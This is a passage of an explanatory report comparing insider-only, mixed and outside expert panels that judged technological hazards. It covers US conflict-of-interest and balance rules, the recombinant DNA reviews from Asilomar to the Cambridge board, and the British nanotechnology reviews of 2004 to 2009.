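# How insider-only scientific panels judged their own field's hazards, compared with outside reviews

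## What counts as an insider panel, and how two reviews can be compared

In an expert risk review, a group of specialists judges how much harm a technology, substance or experiment could do, and usually recommends how to respond. Governments, science academies and companies commission such reviews. Researchers occasionally review the risks of their own work, as molecular biologists did in 1975 when they met at Asilomar, California, to set rules for their gene-splicing experiments.

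The people who build a new technology often understand it best. A review that relies on them gets the best information available, but it also leaves the judgment to people who may lose grants, sales or standing if they find a serious danger. Critics suspect such panels of underrating dangers, while defenders reply that outsiders overrate dangers they only half understand. Since the 1970s, panels with different kinds of members have reviewed gene splicing, nanotechnology, synthetic biology (the design of new organisms), geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and artificial intelligence, so both suspicions can be checked against the record.

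The Science Advisory Board of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a typical example of the formal kind. It has more than 100 experts, who keep their jobs in universities, industry, state government and environmental groups. *EPA's Science Advisory Board Panels* (2001), an audit by GAO, the investigative office of Congress, describes how its panels work. A standing committee of the Board receives a topic, and its chair and an EPA staff member put together a panel, often after asking industry and environmental organisations for names. The Board's staff director makes the final choice. The panel meets in public and sends a published report to the head of the agency.

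The National Academies, a federally chartered body that advises the US government on science, medicine and engineering, start each study from a written statement of task. According to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, independent experts then review the draft, partly to check that it covers the whole task without going beyond it. Under the U.S. Code (2024), a federal advisory committee only advises, and the responsible official or agency decides.

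### Insiders and outsiders

An insider is someone whose research, career or income depends on the technology under review. An outsider is anyone else on the review, such as a scientist from another field, a lawyer, an ethicist, a campaigner or a citizen. On an insider-only panel, all or nearly all of the members who vote or sign are insiders. On a mixed panel, both insiders and outsiders help decide the conclusions. In an outside review, insiders give evidence on the conclusions but do not decide them.

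Suppose a government asks seven people whether a new carbon nanofibre is safe to use in paint. Four are chemists and engineers who make such fibres. The others are a lawyer, a trade unionist and a toxicologist who studies how dust damages lungs. The toxicologist is as much a scientist as the chemists and may know more about the hazard, but would have the same career if nobody ever made another nanofibre. That makes the toxicologist an outsider and the panel mixed. If the toxicologist then received a five-year grant from a national nanotechnology programme and put half of the laboratory to work on nanofibres, the toxicologist would depend more on the field. No rule fixes the point at which such dependence makes someone an insider. It also helps to distinguish upstream scientists, who develop a technology, from downstream scientists, who study its effects on health and the environment, because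 a panel with many scientists may still have very few downstream ones.

Job titles are a poor guide to who is an insider. GAO found that a panelist's main employer often reveals too little about their perspective, because people have other significant affiliations. Counting votes can also miss some of the influence insiders have. In *Testimony of Francesca T. Grifo, Ph.D*, a statement to a House hearing on the EPA, Grifo (2013) warned that experts with a stake can sway a panel by dominating the discussion and pressing their colleagues, as well as by voting. An outside review in which insiders do most of the talking may be closer to a mixed panel than its membership list suggests.

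### Three parts of a conclusion

A reassuring conclusion is a finding that the hazard is low or that no new restriction is needed. A panel can reach one of these findings without the other, so it helps to record how large each panel said the hazard was, how confident it was, and what it recommended.

The nanofibre panel might find lung damage unlikely, admit that it had only two short animal studies to go on, and advise keeping the fibre out of paint until someone has run a longer one. Another panel might call the hazard grave, feel certain of it, and recommend no new rule because existing workplace law already covers the case. A tally of "reassuring" and "alarming" reports would misdescribe both, because a panel's view of the hazard, its confidence in that view and its advice can vary separately. Readers most easily overlook the confidence, since "we found no evidence of harm" can mean that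 many good studies found no harm or that nobody had looked.

The recommendation can also legitimately diverge from the science, because how much certainty to require before acting is a question of policy. Two panels that read the evidence identically can therefore give opposite advice. Moy (2005), in *Political and Professional Considerations in the Appointment of Federal Advisory Committee Members*, quotes the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro on this point. Scientists generally will not call something a cause until they are very confident that chance did not produce the association. That standard is sensible for publishing papers, but an agency with hundreds of lives at stake may decide to act on much less. Moy adds, drawing on the policy scholar Ted Greenwood, that expert panels often do not admit when they have gone beyond what they know, and that their credentials make a value judgment look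 like a finding.

### Why two panels might differ

An insider-only panel might judge a hazard less serious than a mixed panel does for at least five reasons, and whom to believe depends heavily on which reasons apply.

Insiders may play down a hazard because they would lose money or work if it were found to be dangerous. Grifo cites analyses of research on drugs, second-hand smoke and soft drinks in which scientists with a financial stake published results that favoured their own interests or their funders', a pattern known as the funding effect. Those analyses cover published studies, and a panel that has to agree on a joint text may behave differently. If material interest is the main cause, insiders should express the least concern where a restriction would hurt them most, and those with nothing left to lose, such as the retired, should judge hazards more as outsiders do. Material interest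 can also lead insiders to stress a danger when it brings in research money, when the rules would fall mainly on a competitor, or when a modest restriction they impose on themselves might prevent a harsher one from a legislature.

**Training and familiarity.** In another passage that Moy quotes, Shapiro argues that people in the same scientific subspecialty develop similar biases, and Moy borrows the phrase "tunnel vision" for the result. Someone who has handled a material for twenty years without an accident easily comes to think of it as ordinary. On this account, insiders should be calm even when they have no financial stake, and calmest about hazards outside their discipline, such as the effect of a chemist's product on river life. Insiders will be more worried than outsiders when their training makes a particular failure vivid to them, for instance because they have seen near misses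 that never reached the press.

Insiders may judge a hazard differently from outsiders because they know more about it, and they may be right. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of science academies, notes in its conflict-of-interest policy that the most competent people in a field often hold the very positions that look like conflicts. If superior knowledge explains the difference, insiders should rate some hazards higher than outsiders do and others lower, depending on the facts. They should be the first to warn of dangers visible only from inside the laboratory. Outsiders should move towards the insiders' view as they learn more, and later events should show that the insiders were right. It is hard to check this against later events, because some hazards take decades to appear and some warnings lead to precautions that prevent the harm.

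**Selection by the sponsor.** Whoever appoints a panel may pick people for the answer they are likely to give, in which case the sponsor's wishes shape both the mix of members and the verdict. In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, hand-picked five scientists to review the effects of greenhouse gases. Their report questioned the severity of global warming and broke with the broad scientific consensus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Selection can also favor greater alarm about a hazard. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the US Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine activist, replaced all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines, and that the committee then voted to downgrade its recommendations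 for COVID-19 shots and for hepatitis B vaccination of newborns. If a sponsor selects members this way, the verdict should match its wishes whatever the proportion of insiders, and an insider panel will be alarmed if the sponsor chose alarmed insiders.

A panel's **remit** is the question it was asked, including what it was told to leave out. US advisory committees receive theirs in a charter, which must define the committee's mission and specific duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. A panel told to ignore military uses will not report on them, however worried its members are. If remit explains why two panels disagree, swapping their members would not change either panel's answer. Insiders would then give the more alarming answer whenever their sponsor asked about the worst case and the outsiders' sponsor asked about ordinary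 use.

Several of these factors can affect one panel at once. For example, a sponsor who wants a reassuring report can choose insiders with a stake in the outcome and also give them a narrow question.

### Matched pairs

Comparing an insider-only review of gene splicing with a mixed review of nanotechnology reveals little about the panels, because the hazards differ. The best evidence comes from matched pairs, in which two panels with different kinds of members review the same document, experiment or system at about the same time. Both panels then judge the same hazard on mostly the same evidence, so a difference in the hazard can't explain a disagreement. If their remits also match, the remaining possible explanations are the members' interests, training and knowledge, how they were selected, and chance.

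Comparisons of insider and outside reviews usually give too little weight to luck. One persuasive member can sway a panel of ten, so a single pair of reviews proves little, and several pairs with the same result are much stronger evidence. Statistical studies of many panels can average out such accidents, but they lose most of the detail. A pair of reviews also can't easily separate the effects of panelists' interests from those of their training, since the same people have both. Separating them requires looking at who dissented within each panel and what they stood to lose.

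Paired insider and outside reviews are rare, mainly because sponsors do not like paying twice for an answer. A second review often takes place because somebody disliked the first, and its organisers then choose their members and their question with the earlier verdict in mind. A later review can also draw on new evidence. Even reviews of the same document may address different questions. Of three panels that considered the EPA's draft guidelines on cancer risk, one dealt specifically with how they applied to children.

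When two panels with different compositions reach the same verdict, their agreement counts against the idea that composition drove it, but doesn't show that the verdict was correct. Both panels will normally have read the same literature, with the same gaps. If nobody has tested the effects of thirty years of exposure, for example, neither panel can know them. The outsiders may also have deferred to the insiders on technical points, which would make the two opinions less independent. If the panels disagree about the size of a hazard, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

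### Conflict of interest, bias and "fairly balanced"

US practice distinguishes a conflict of interest, which is a panel member's personal stake in the outcome, from bias, which is a settled view on the question. The classic statement of this distinction is the National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), replaced in 2021. It defined a conflict as a current financial or other interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. A conflict normally kept a person off the committee, unless the Academies judged it unavoidable and promptly disclosed it. Bias covered views that people hold on intellectual grounds or through close identification with a group. It was usually acceptable if the Academies also appointed people who leaned the other way, but someone unwilling to consider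 contrary evidence could not serve. Grifo summarizes this approach as eliminating conflicts and managing bias.

An insider does not necessarily have a conflict of interest. Under the 2003 policy, the Academies let scientists sit on a committee about a field's funding priorities even if their institution did research in that field. They treated the affiliation as a possible bias to weigh in the committee's overall makeup. But people could not be members of a committee whose central purpose was to evaluate their own work or their employer's. They could only give it information, as in an outside review.

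The current rules leave a similar gap. The National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, revised in January 2025, bars people from a committee if its work could "directly and predictably" affect their current financial interests. It exempts individual assets worth less than $15,000, and research support that a funder awards on merit without restrictions on the work or its publication. Business relationships that ended within the last five years, and public positions on the central issue, only have to be disclosed. A committee of only academics who depend on public grants for the technology under review could therefore have no conflicts under these rules and still be an insider-only panel.

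POGO (2021), a letter from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argues that these rules are too narrow even for financial conflicts. Its main example is an Academies committee on the cost of drugs wasted in oversized vials. At least seven of the 14 members had current or past ties to drug companies that the committee's report did not mention, and two more had conflicts that the Academies had disclosed as unavoidable. The committee advised Congress not to make manufacturers repay the cost of the discarded drugs. The case fits the suspicion about insiders well, but no second committee with different members studied the question, so nobody can tell what people without such ties would have advised.

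The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to groups that federal agencies or the President set up or use to obtain advice. Their membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view and in relation to the committee's work, and neither the appointing authority nor any special interest may improperly influence the advice. The Act does not cover groups made up wholly of federal employees or a company's own review board. A separate section sets similar duties on conflicts of interest and balance for Academies committees.

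The balance requirement applies to the panel as a whole, whereas conflict rules apply to each member. In practice, the conflict rules can go unapplied without anyone deciding to set them aside. The criminal statute on financial conflicts covers only matters that focus on identifiable people, companies or industries, and GAO found that EPA staff had regarded almost all of the Board's reviews as too broad for the statute to apply. On a panel about 1,3-butadiene, an industrial chemical, two members owned stock in companies that made or distributed it. The staff had not asked for the details needed to tell whether those members needed a waiver.

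The Act does not define "fairly balanced". Moy suggests that fair balance might even require members from outside the relevant sciences when a question calls for judgment as well as knowledge, as it nearly always does. Courts did little to settle the matter, and by 2005 most challenges to a committee's composition had failed.

Two judges ruled the other way in 2026. On January 30 a federal judge held that the Energy Department had broken the Act when it set up its climate group. The plaintiffs had complained of secrecy and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026), a lack of balance. On March 16 another judge found that Kennedy's vaccine appointments did not meet the balance requirement, and blocked 13 appointees from serving. The government appealed the block. Raymond reports that at a hearing on October 6, the appeals court's chief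 judge said the order did not explain why the law allowed such a remedy. The vaccine committee had not met since March.

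## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1978: biologists raise the alarm, then withdraw it

Scientists make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces. They put the hybrid molecule into a host cell, usually the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which copies the molecule every time it divides.

Molecular biologists were the first to call recombinant DNA research dangerous. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to use *E. coli* to carry DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard of the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and telephoned Berg to object that the bacterium lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes in detail what followed.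 Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, for most of the controversy.

By 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had made gene splicing much easier, and scientists began telephoning Berg for materials. Berg recalled callers who wanted to do "some kind of horror experiment" and had given no thought to its dangers, according to *An Absolute Good?*, a 2025 Distillations article for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting.

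In July 1974 Berg and ten co-signatories, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. Nobody had shown that the technique had harmed anyone, but the signatories wanted a pause because they could not estimate the risk. One of them, David Baltimore of MIT, set aside his own polio experiments.

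### Asilomar, February 1975

The meeting opened at Asilomar on February 24, 1975. Berg chose the participants, about 150 scientists from the United States and 12 other countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists. It was an insider-only panel, although a few lawyers spoke. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

Three working groups brought draft safety rules. The group on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, proposed strict and elaborate rules. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infection, asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that K12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely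 to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

The group on animal viruses thought existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses would be enough for most experiments. One member, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis, wrote a minority report asking colleagues to wait until safer carriers for viral DNA existed. A day later the group issued a new report closer to Lewis's position. Familiarity with a hazard evidently made some people more cautious and others less so. Anderson knew epidemics at first hand and found the proposed rules excessive, while Lewis worked with hybrid viruses and wanted tighter ones.

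On the third evening the lawyers described how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might get the final say over the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the participants more determined to finish the job themselves. The next morning they agreed by a show of hands that work should resume with safeguards.

The organisers' statement sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class to a level of containment. Containment could be physical, using secure laboratories and careful procedures, or biological, using host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes strains that would die almost instantly in the air or the human gut. The participants also agreed that nobody should do certain experiments in any existing laboratory. Four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen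 and the geneticist James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter. The day after the meeting, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules. Formal guidelines followed in June 1976.

The Asilomar participants considered only part of what troubled people about gene splicing. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, notes that they discussed the conditions under which research should proceed, not whether it should. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, shows that the press was already writing about "human genetic engineering" in the early 1970s. The Asilomar recommendations, however, dealt with laboratory hazards. Biological warfare came up in conversation, according to Distillations, but did not change that focus. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular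 biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone, but the meeting never formally discussed it.

One of the four non-scientists at the Asilomar conference invited many of its leaders back 25 years later. This participant recalls in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) that they agreed the original conference had succeeded only because its organisers deliberately narrowed the questions.

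Within those limits, the insiders were cautious even though it hindered their own research. They gave up promising experiments before anyone had shown harm, then accepted rules that forced many of them to look for scarce high-security laboratories. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, stopped experiments already under way and argued for tighter restrictions in some areas than those proposed in the 1974 letter.

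Fear of harsher rules from Congress may explain part of this. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans wanted to protect their lead. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, had heard one European complain that the Americans had obtained the first exciting results and were now using a moratorium to keep others out. But Pollack and others had objected privately in 1971, long before any legislature took an interest, so the worry was probably sincere. Synthetic biologists later borrowed the Asilomar model, and a panel of AI researchers met at the same site.

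### Bethesda, Falmouth and Ascot

The 1976 guidelines rested largely on guesses about what *E. coli* might do with foreign genes. On August 31, 1976, the NIH held a meeting on enteric (gut-dwelling) bacteria in Bethesda, Maryland. In June 1977, a larger workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought together infectious disease specialists and molecular biologists, including Sydney Brenner, one of the Asilomar organisers. The main question was whether someone could accidentally turn K12 into a germ that causes epidemics.

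K12 came from a hospital patient in the 1920s, and laboratories had grown it ever since. Evidence indicated that it could no longer settle in a healthy human gut. Bacteria carrying foreign DNA also tended to lose out to their unmodified relatives unless conditions favoured them. A germ needs many traits at once to cause an epidemic, and a stray piece of DNA was very unlikely to supply them all. The Falmouth specialists concluded that the conversion of K12 into a dangerous gut germ was not a serious hazard.

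Sherwood Gorbach, who edited the Falmouth papers, wrote to Fredrickson on July 14, 1977. Ten days later the New York Times printed a piece titled "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The Journal of Infectious Diseases published the papers, as *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*, in 1978, so the public could not read the evidence until months after hearing the good news.

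The Ascot meeting dealt with viruses. In November 1977 a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists, complained that the American rules on viral DNA were far too strict and asked for a group of virologists to review them. EMBO's John Tooze repeated the request at a public NIH hearing in December. *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) reported an overflow crowd at the hearing.

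The workshop at Ascot, England, in January 1978 was smaller, for selected virologists from seven countries. Its organisers did not officially invite the British government's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, whose members included representatives of laboratory staff and the public. After three days the virologists concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no riskier than working with the virus itself, and usually less risky. They recommended much lighter containment for most viruses. The NIH adopted their advice with few changes in its revised guidelines of December 1978, where it also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

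Members of the EMBO committee had reasons to want this result. They argued that their laboratories would be at a disadvantage if European rules were stricter than American ones. One member, the Swedish virologist Lennart Philipson, had proposed an experiment with DNA from an adenovirus that causes respiratory infections. The committee approved the experiment at a lower containment level than American rules then allowed.

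### New evidence or outside pressure?

Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) uses archives and interviews to compare American and British policy, and argues that scientists defused the controversy through the three meetings. In Wright's view, a narrow group turned a limited finding into a general reassurance. The K12 finding concerned one strain and one kind of disaster. It provided little information about other host organisms, or about an engineered bacterium that might injure a laboratory worker without spreading further, but a newspaper reader could easily have taken it as a verdict on the whole technology. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), Wright makes the broader claim that governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public settled the matter by exerting their interests, not by solving the technical problems. Wright had a settled view on the question,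 having raised the alarm over a planned laboratory at the University of Michigan in 1976.

Some of the timing supports this account. Anderson had already presented reassuring evidence on K12 at Asilomar, and the plasmid group had made similar calculations, so part of the case for looser rules existed when the scientists chose strict ones. In EMBO's own safety experiment, researchers joined DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, to DNA that multiplies in bacteria, and tested whether the hybrids could infect mouse cells. None was as infective as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less so. But EMBO's committee first cited these results in February 1980, more than a year after the NIH had relaxed its rules on viruses. In 1979 critics were still complaining that nobody had answered important questions from Falmouth, and that some supposedly disabled bacteria had survived in people better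 than expected.

The scientists also had more at stake by then. In 1976, two years after signing the letter that asked for a pause, Boyer co-founded Genentech to make money from recombinant DNA.

The scientists replied that they had learned more. In February 1978 Berg drafted a revision of the 1974 letter, citing more than 250 studies involving recombinant DNA, with no sign of harm to people or the environment. He wrote that these years had "strikingly altered our assessment". Berg never published the revision, because the pressure for legislation was already fading. Curtiss also came to regard experiments with K12 as harmless and called for looser rules on them. Biologists had also discovered a basic difference in how bacteria and animals turn genes into proteins, which made a bacterium less likely to make a protein from an animal gene.

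This reply is convincing on K12 but less so on the rest. A few hundred studies without an accident cannot rule out a rare one, especially if few of the researchers were looking for harm. Curtiss's change of mind still deserves more weight than Watson's, because Curtiss had given up experiments when the danger seemed real. Watson had called at Asilomar for an end to the pause, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, had immediately asked what had changed in six months.

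Some of the specialists who gave reassurance about K12 were really outsiders, since a physician who studies gut infections does not depend on gene splicing for a living. The Ascot meeting fits Wright's argument better, because a committee that included scientists who wanted to do the experiments requested it, and virologists alone drew the conclusions.

### The Cambridge board

In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest of the four levels of physical containment. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held crowded hearings on the plan. That summer the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to judge the danger to residents.

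The city manager picked local people with no personal or professional interest in the research. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in the magazine of Science for the People, lists a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a businessman, a saleswoman, an engineer, a homemaker and a university teacher. The first chairman, the city's acting health commissioner, gave up the right to vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The board did not exclude people with opinions, and one member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, was sympathetic to Science for the People.

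No insiders voted on the board, so its review was an outside one. The board met every two weeks for more than four months. Its members visited laboratories at Harvard and MIT and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. Park and Thacher count 75 hours of testimony, while Distillations reports more than 100. The members saw themselves as a citizens' court and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

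In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with further safeguards: stronger safety committees at the universities, a citywide biohazards committee, checks for escaping organisms and health monitoring of laboratory workers. The council turned the recommendations into an ordinance, which also banned research at P4, the highest level of containment. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city now forbade work that the NIH allowed.

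The NIH's advisory committee, made up mainly of biomedical researchers, had written its guidelines for the same kinds of experiment less than a year earlier. The two reviews are closely comparable, and both allowed the research. The main difference was that the Cambridge board trusted the scientists' estimates less. Krimsky wrote that many claims of safety rested on analogy, evolutionary theory and "extravagant extrapolations" from little data. In its report, the board credited its broad membership with keeping sympathy for the scientists' funding and careers out of the decision.

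Outside members did not broaden the inquiry, however. The council had asked only about public health, and the board described the philosophical issues as beyond its charge. Park and Thacher wanted the board to ask who would profit from genetic engineering and who would bear the risks, and they regretted that it took such a moderate position.

A later change at the NIH is further evidence that outsiders did not necessarily oppose the research. In late 1978, after prodding from the health secretary, Fredrickson broadened the advisory committee's membership. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on it, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that people came to see it as representative of the whole spectrum of public opinion. The rules still kept getting looser, and by January 1980 the NIH had put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern. When some of the Asilomar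 organisers then backed proposals to abolish the committee and make the guidelines voluntary, Fredrickson and its new chairman, a former congressman, chose to relax the rules further but keep the committee.

### The view after fifty years

The accident that biologists feared in 1974 has not happened. Companies have grown engineered bacteria in vats of thousands of litres without causing any known epidemic, though some bacteria have escaped. In June 1982 a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge. Scheffler describes a crisis for the company, whose president sampled sewer water, but mentions no illness.

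The precautions seem to have done the field fairly little harm. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee together set research back by two or three years at most. Cambridge's extra rules even helped attract Biogen, which picked the city in 1980 partly because its regulations were settled, while neighbouring towns might still impose rules of any kind. By 2024 some 90 communities in Greater Boston had rules of their own, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world.

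The people involved have never agreed on whether the alarm was a mistake. Watson called the affair "hopelessly overblown" in 1977. Baltimore told Distillations that things would have been much worse without the alarm. Walters points out that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the risk, so the later safety record cannot show that the pause was foolish. The record also cannot show that the virologists at Ascot reasoned well, because they could have been right by luck.

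Fifty years without a laboratory epidemic also provide no evidence about most of the issues Asilomar left out, including deliberate uses of the same techniques. The serious harm that Walters describes came from deliberate use in people, which Mertz had worried about in the early 1970s. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without authorisation, and the NIH penalised him. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a gene-transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Governments dealt with weapons separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month after Asilomar. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) marks the anniversaries of the meeting and the convention together.

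## Nanotechnology, 2003 to 2009: a mixed British panel and three verdicts on one American safety plan

Nanotechnology is the making and use of structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Computer chips, drug carriers, stain-proof coatings and some sunscreens all use it, but they have little in common except the size of these structures. When the British government sought a view on nanotechnology in 2003, outsiders held half the seats on the panel, whereas at Asilomar molecular biologists had judged the hazards of their own experiments with a few lawyers observing.

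### Why size can make a material dangerous

A substance that is harmless as a lump may be harmful as a very fine powder, because the powder has much more surface to react with living tissue. A sphere's surface area per unit of volume is 6 divided by its diameter, so particles a tenth as wide have ten times as much surface for the same weight. A gram of titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, has roughly 7 square metres of surface in grains 200 nanometres wide and roughly 70 in grains 20 nanometres wide.

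Small particles can also settle deep in the lungs, and they probably enter cells more easily than large ones. The shape of carbon nanotubes, which are hollow threads of carbon, may add to the hazard. Immune cells clear dust from the lung by swallowing it, but they cannot swallow a stiff fibre longer than themselves. This is partly why asbestos fibres cause lasting inflammation.

Most products that contain nanomaterials hold them inside a solid, where nobody can breathe them in. The Council for Science and Technology's *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007), a review by the British government's senior science advisers, warns that the particles may still come free during manufacture or as a product wears out. In the early 2000s, safety tests on the ordinary form of a chemical revealed little about its nano form, which hardly anyone had tested.

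### The British panel of 2004

The science minister, Lord Sainsbury, commissioned the study in June 2003 from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering. They published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* in July 2004. Their remit was much wider than the one the Asilomar organisers had set themselves. It covered present and future uses, health, the environment, ethics, social effects and gaps in regulation.

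Seven of the working group's 14 members were insiders. Six were university researchers who made or measured nanoscale structures, and the seventh was Ray Oliver of the chemical company ICI. The chair, Ann Dowling, was an outsider, a mechanical engineer. The other outsiders included Anthony Seaton, a physician who had spent much of his career on lung diseases caused by dust, Roland Clift, an environmental engineer, Nick Pidgeon, a social scientist who studies how people perceive risk, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill. Two more came from public-interest groups, Deirdre Hutton from the National Consumer Council and Jonathon Porritt from the environmental charity Forum for the Future. The panel was mixed, although only Seaton and perhaps Clift were downstream scientists.

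The group concluded that many uses of nanotechnology posed no new risk to health or safety, but it was worried about free, manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes. Based on research on air pollution, mineral dusts and medicines, the members thought some of these were likely to be more toxic, weight for weight, than larger particles of the same chemical.

The group advised factories and laboratories to treat the materials as if they were hazardous and to keep them out of waste. It said nobody should use free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. It recommended that the workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, consider lower exposure limits. It also wanted regulators to treat the nano form of a chemical as a new substance, and manufacturers to name nanoparticles on ingredient lists. The group called for a dedicated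 research centre, at £5–6 million a year for ten years, to study toxicity and exposure. It did not support the moratorium on production that some campaigners demanded.

An annex addressed the fear of "grey goo". In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler had imagined tiny robots that copied themselves until they had consumed everything around them and left only this goo, and by 2003 British newspapers were writing about the idea again. The working group found no evidence that anyone would be able to build such machines in the foreseeable future, and wanted regulators to concentrate on more immediate problems. A few weeks earlier, Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued in an article that nanoscale manufacturing would not need self-copying machines.

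The panel was cautious about nanomaterials, which had precedents in asbestos and soot, but calm about grey goo, which had none. Including seven outsiders evidently did not make it fearful in general. The insiders had something to gain from dismissing grey goo, which was bad publicity for their field, but not from asking regulators to treat their materials as hazardous. Because all 14 members issued a joint report, nobody can tell what the insiders would have written alone.

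A member of the group, writing in Physics World, called the report "a welcome dose of common sense". Some of the field's critics broadly agreed. The ETC Group, a campaign group that had called for a moratorium, titled its press release "More Hits than Misses". According to the ETC Group's *UK Report* (2004), the Trades Union Congress also supported the academies and called for strong rules to protect workers.

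### The government's response and the academies' complaint

In February 2005 the government promised "an immediate programme of research" and said it expected substantial progress within two years. It turned down the research centre and relied mainly on what British funders call responsive mode, in which scientists propose their own projects and compete for grants. A coordination group of officials kept track of the gaps.

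By October 2006 the academies had lost patience. In the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006), prepared with members of the original working group, they argued that responsive-mode funding had produced little research on the hazards because the problem crossed disciplines and few people yet worked on it. Most members of the government's five task forces were officials, and the academies strongly recommended adding more independent scientists and social scientists. A European advisory committee had been asking industry for more than three years for safety data on the very fine zinc oxide in sunscreens. Industry had apparently not supplied the data, and the sunscreens were still on sale. The coming European chemicals law would also let companies register a nanomaterial using tests on larger particles of the same chemical.

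The Council for Science and Technology looked into the same complaint and reported in March 2007. Its subgroup was made up mainly of outsiders, including a geologist and a nuclear engineer. It also had three co-opted experts, among them Mark Welland, a nanotechnologist from the 2004 panel, and the toxicologist Ken Donaldson. The Council found that the government had spent £3 million in five years on toxicology and on health and environmental effects. The main funder of engineering research alone was awarding £40 million a year to advance nanotechnology. The Council thought the current risk of exposure was low but still backed the spending on safety research that the academies had asked for. Its remit excluded the question of whether the government had made the right promises.

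Two citizens' panels gave advice similar to the academies'. Participants in a "people's inquiry" run by the think tank Demos wanted nobody to use nanoparticles to clean up land until the long-term effects were known. The other panel, Nanojury, asked for labels on consumer products containing free nanoparticles. The citizens may have heard about the 2004 report, but leaving out insiders did not produce more extreme advice.

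Outsiders and cautious scientists could also worry about the wrong thing. The academies' 2006 paper gave washing machines as an example of a product whose silver nanoparticles would end up in waste water. The Health and Safety Executive determined that one such machine, advertised by Samsung, released silver as ions, which are single charged atoms much smaller than nanoparticles. The academies accepted that, if so, the machine did not use nanotechnology.

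The Responsible Nano Forum's *Beacon or Landmark* (2009) collected 28 reflections on the original report, five years after it was published. Its editor, Hilary Sutcliffe, introduced them with the words "A lot has happened in 5 years….or has it?"

### The American strategy and its three judges

The British advisers had counted £10 million of spending on nanoscale measurement separately from the £3 million on toxicology and related effects. In the United States, a similar choice about what to count led to an open quarrel.

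The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal agencies' work on nanotechnology. It has no research budget of its own and cannot tell its members what to fund. The National Academies' *The National Nanotechnology Initiative and the Genesis of the Environmental, Health, and Safety Strategy* puts the agencies' estimated spending for 2008 at $1,491 million, of which $58.6 million, or just under 4 per cent, was for environmental, health and safety research. The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, accounted for half of the safety money.

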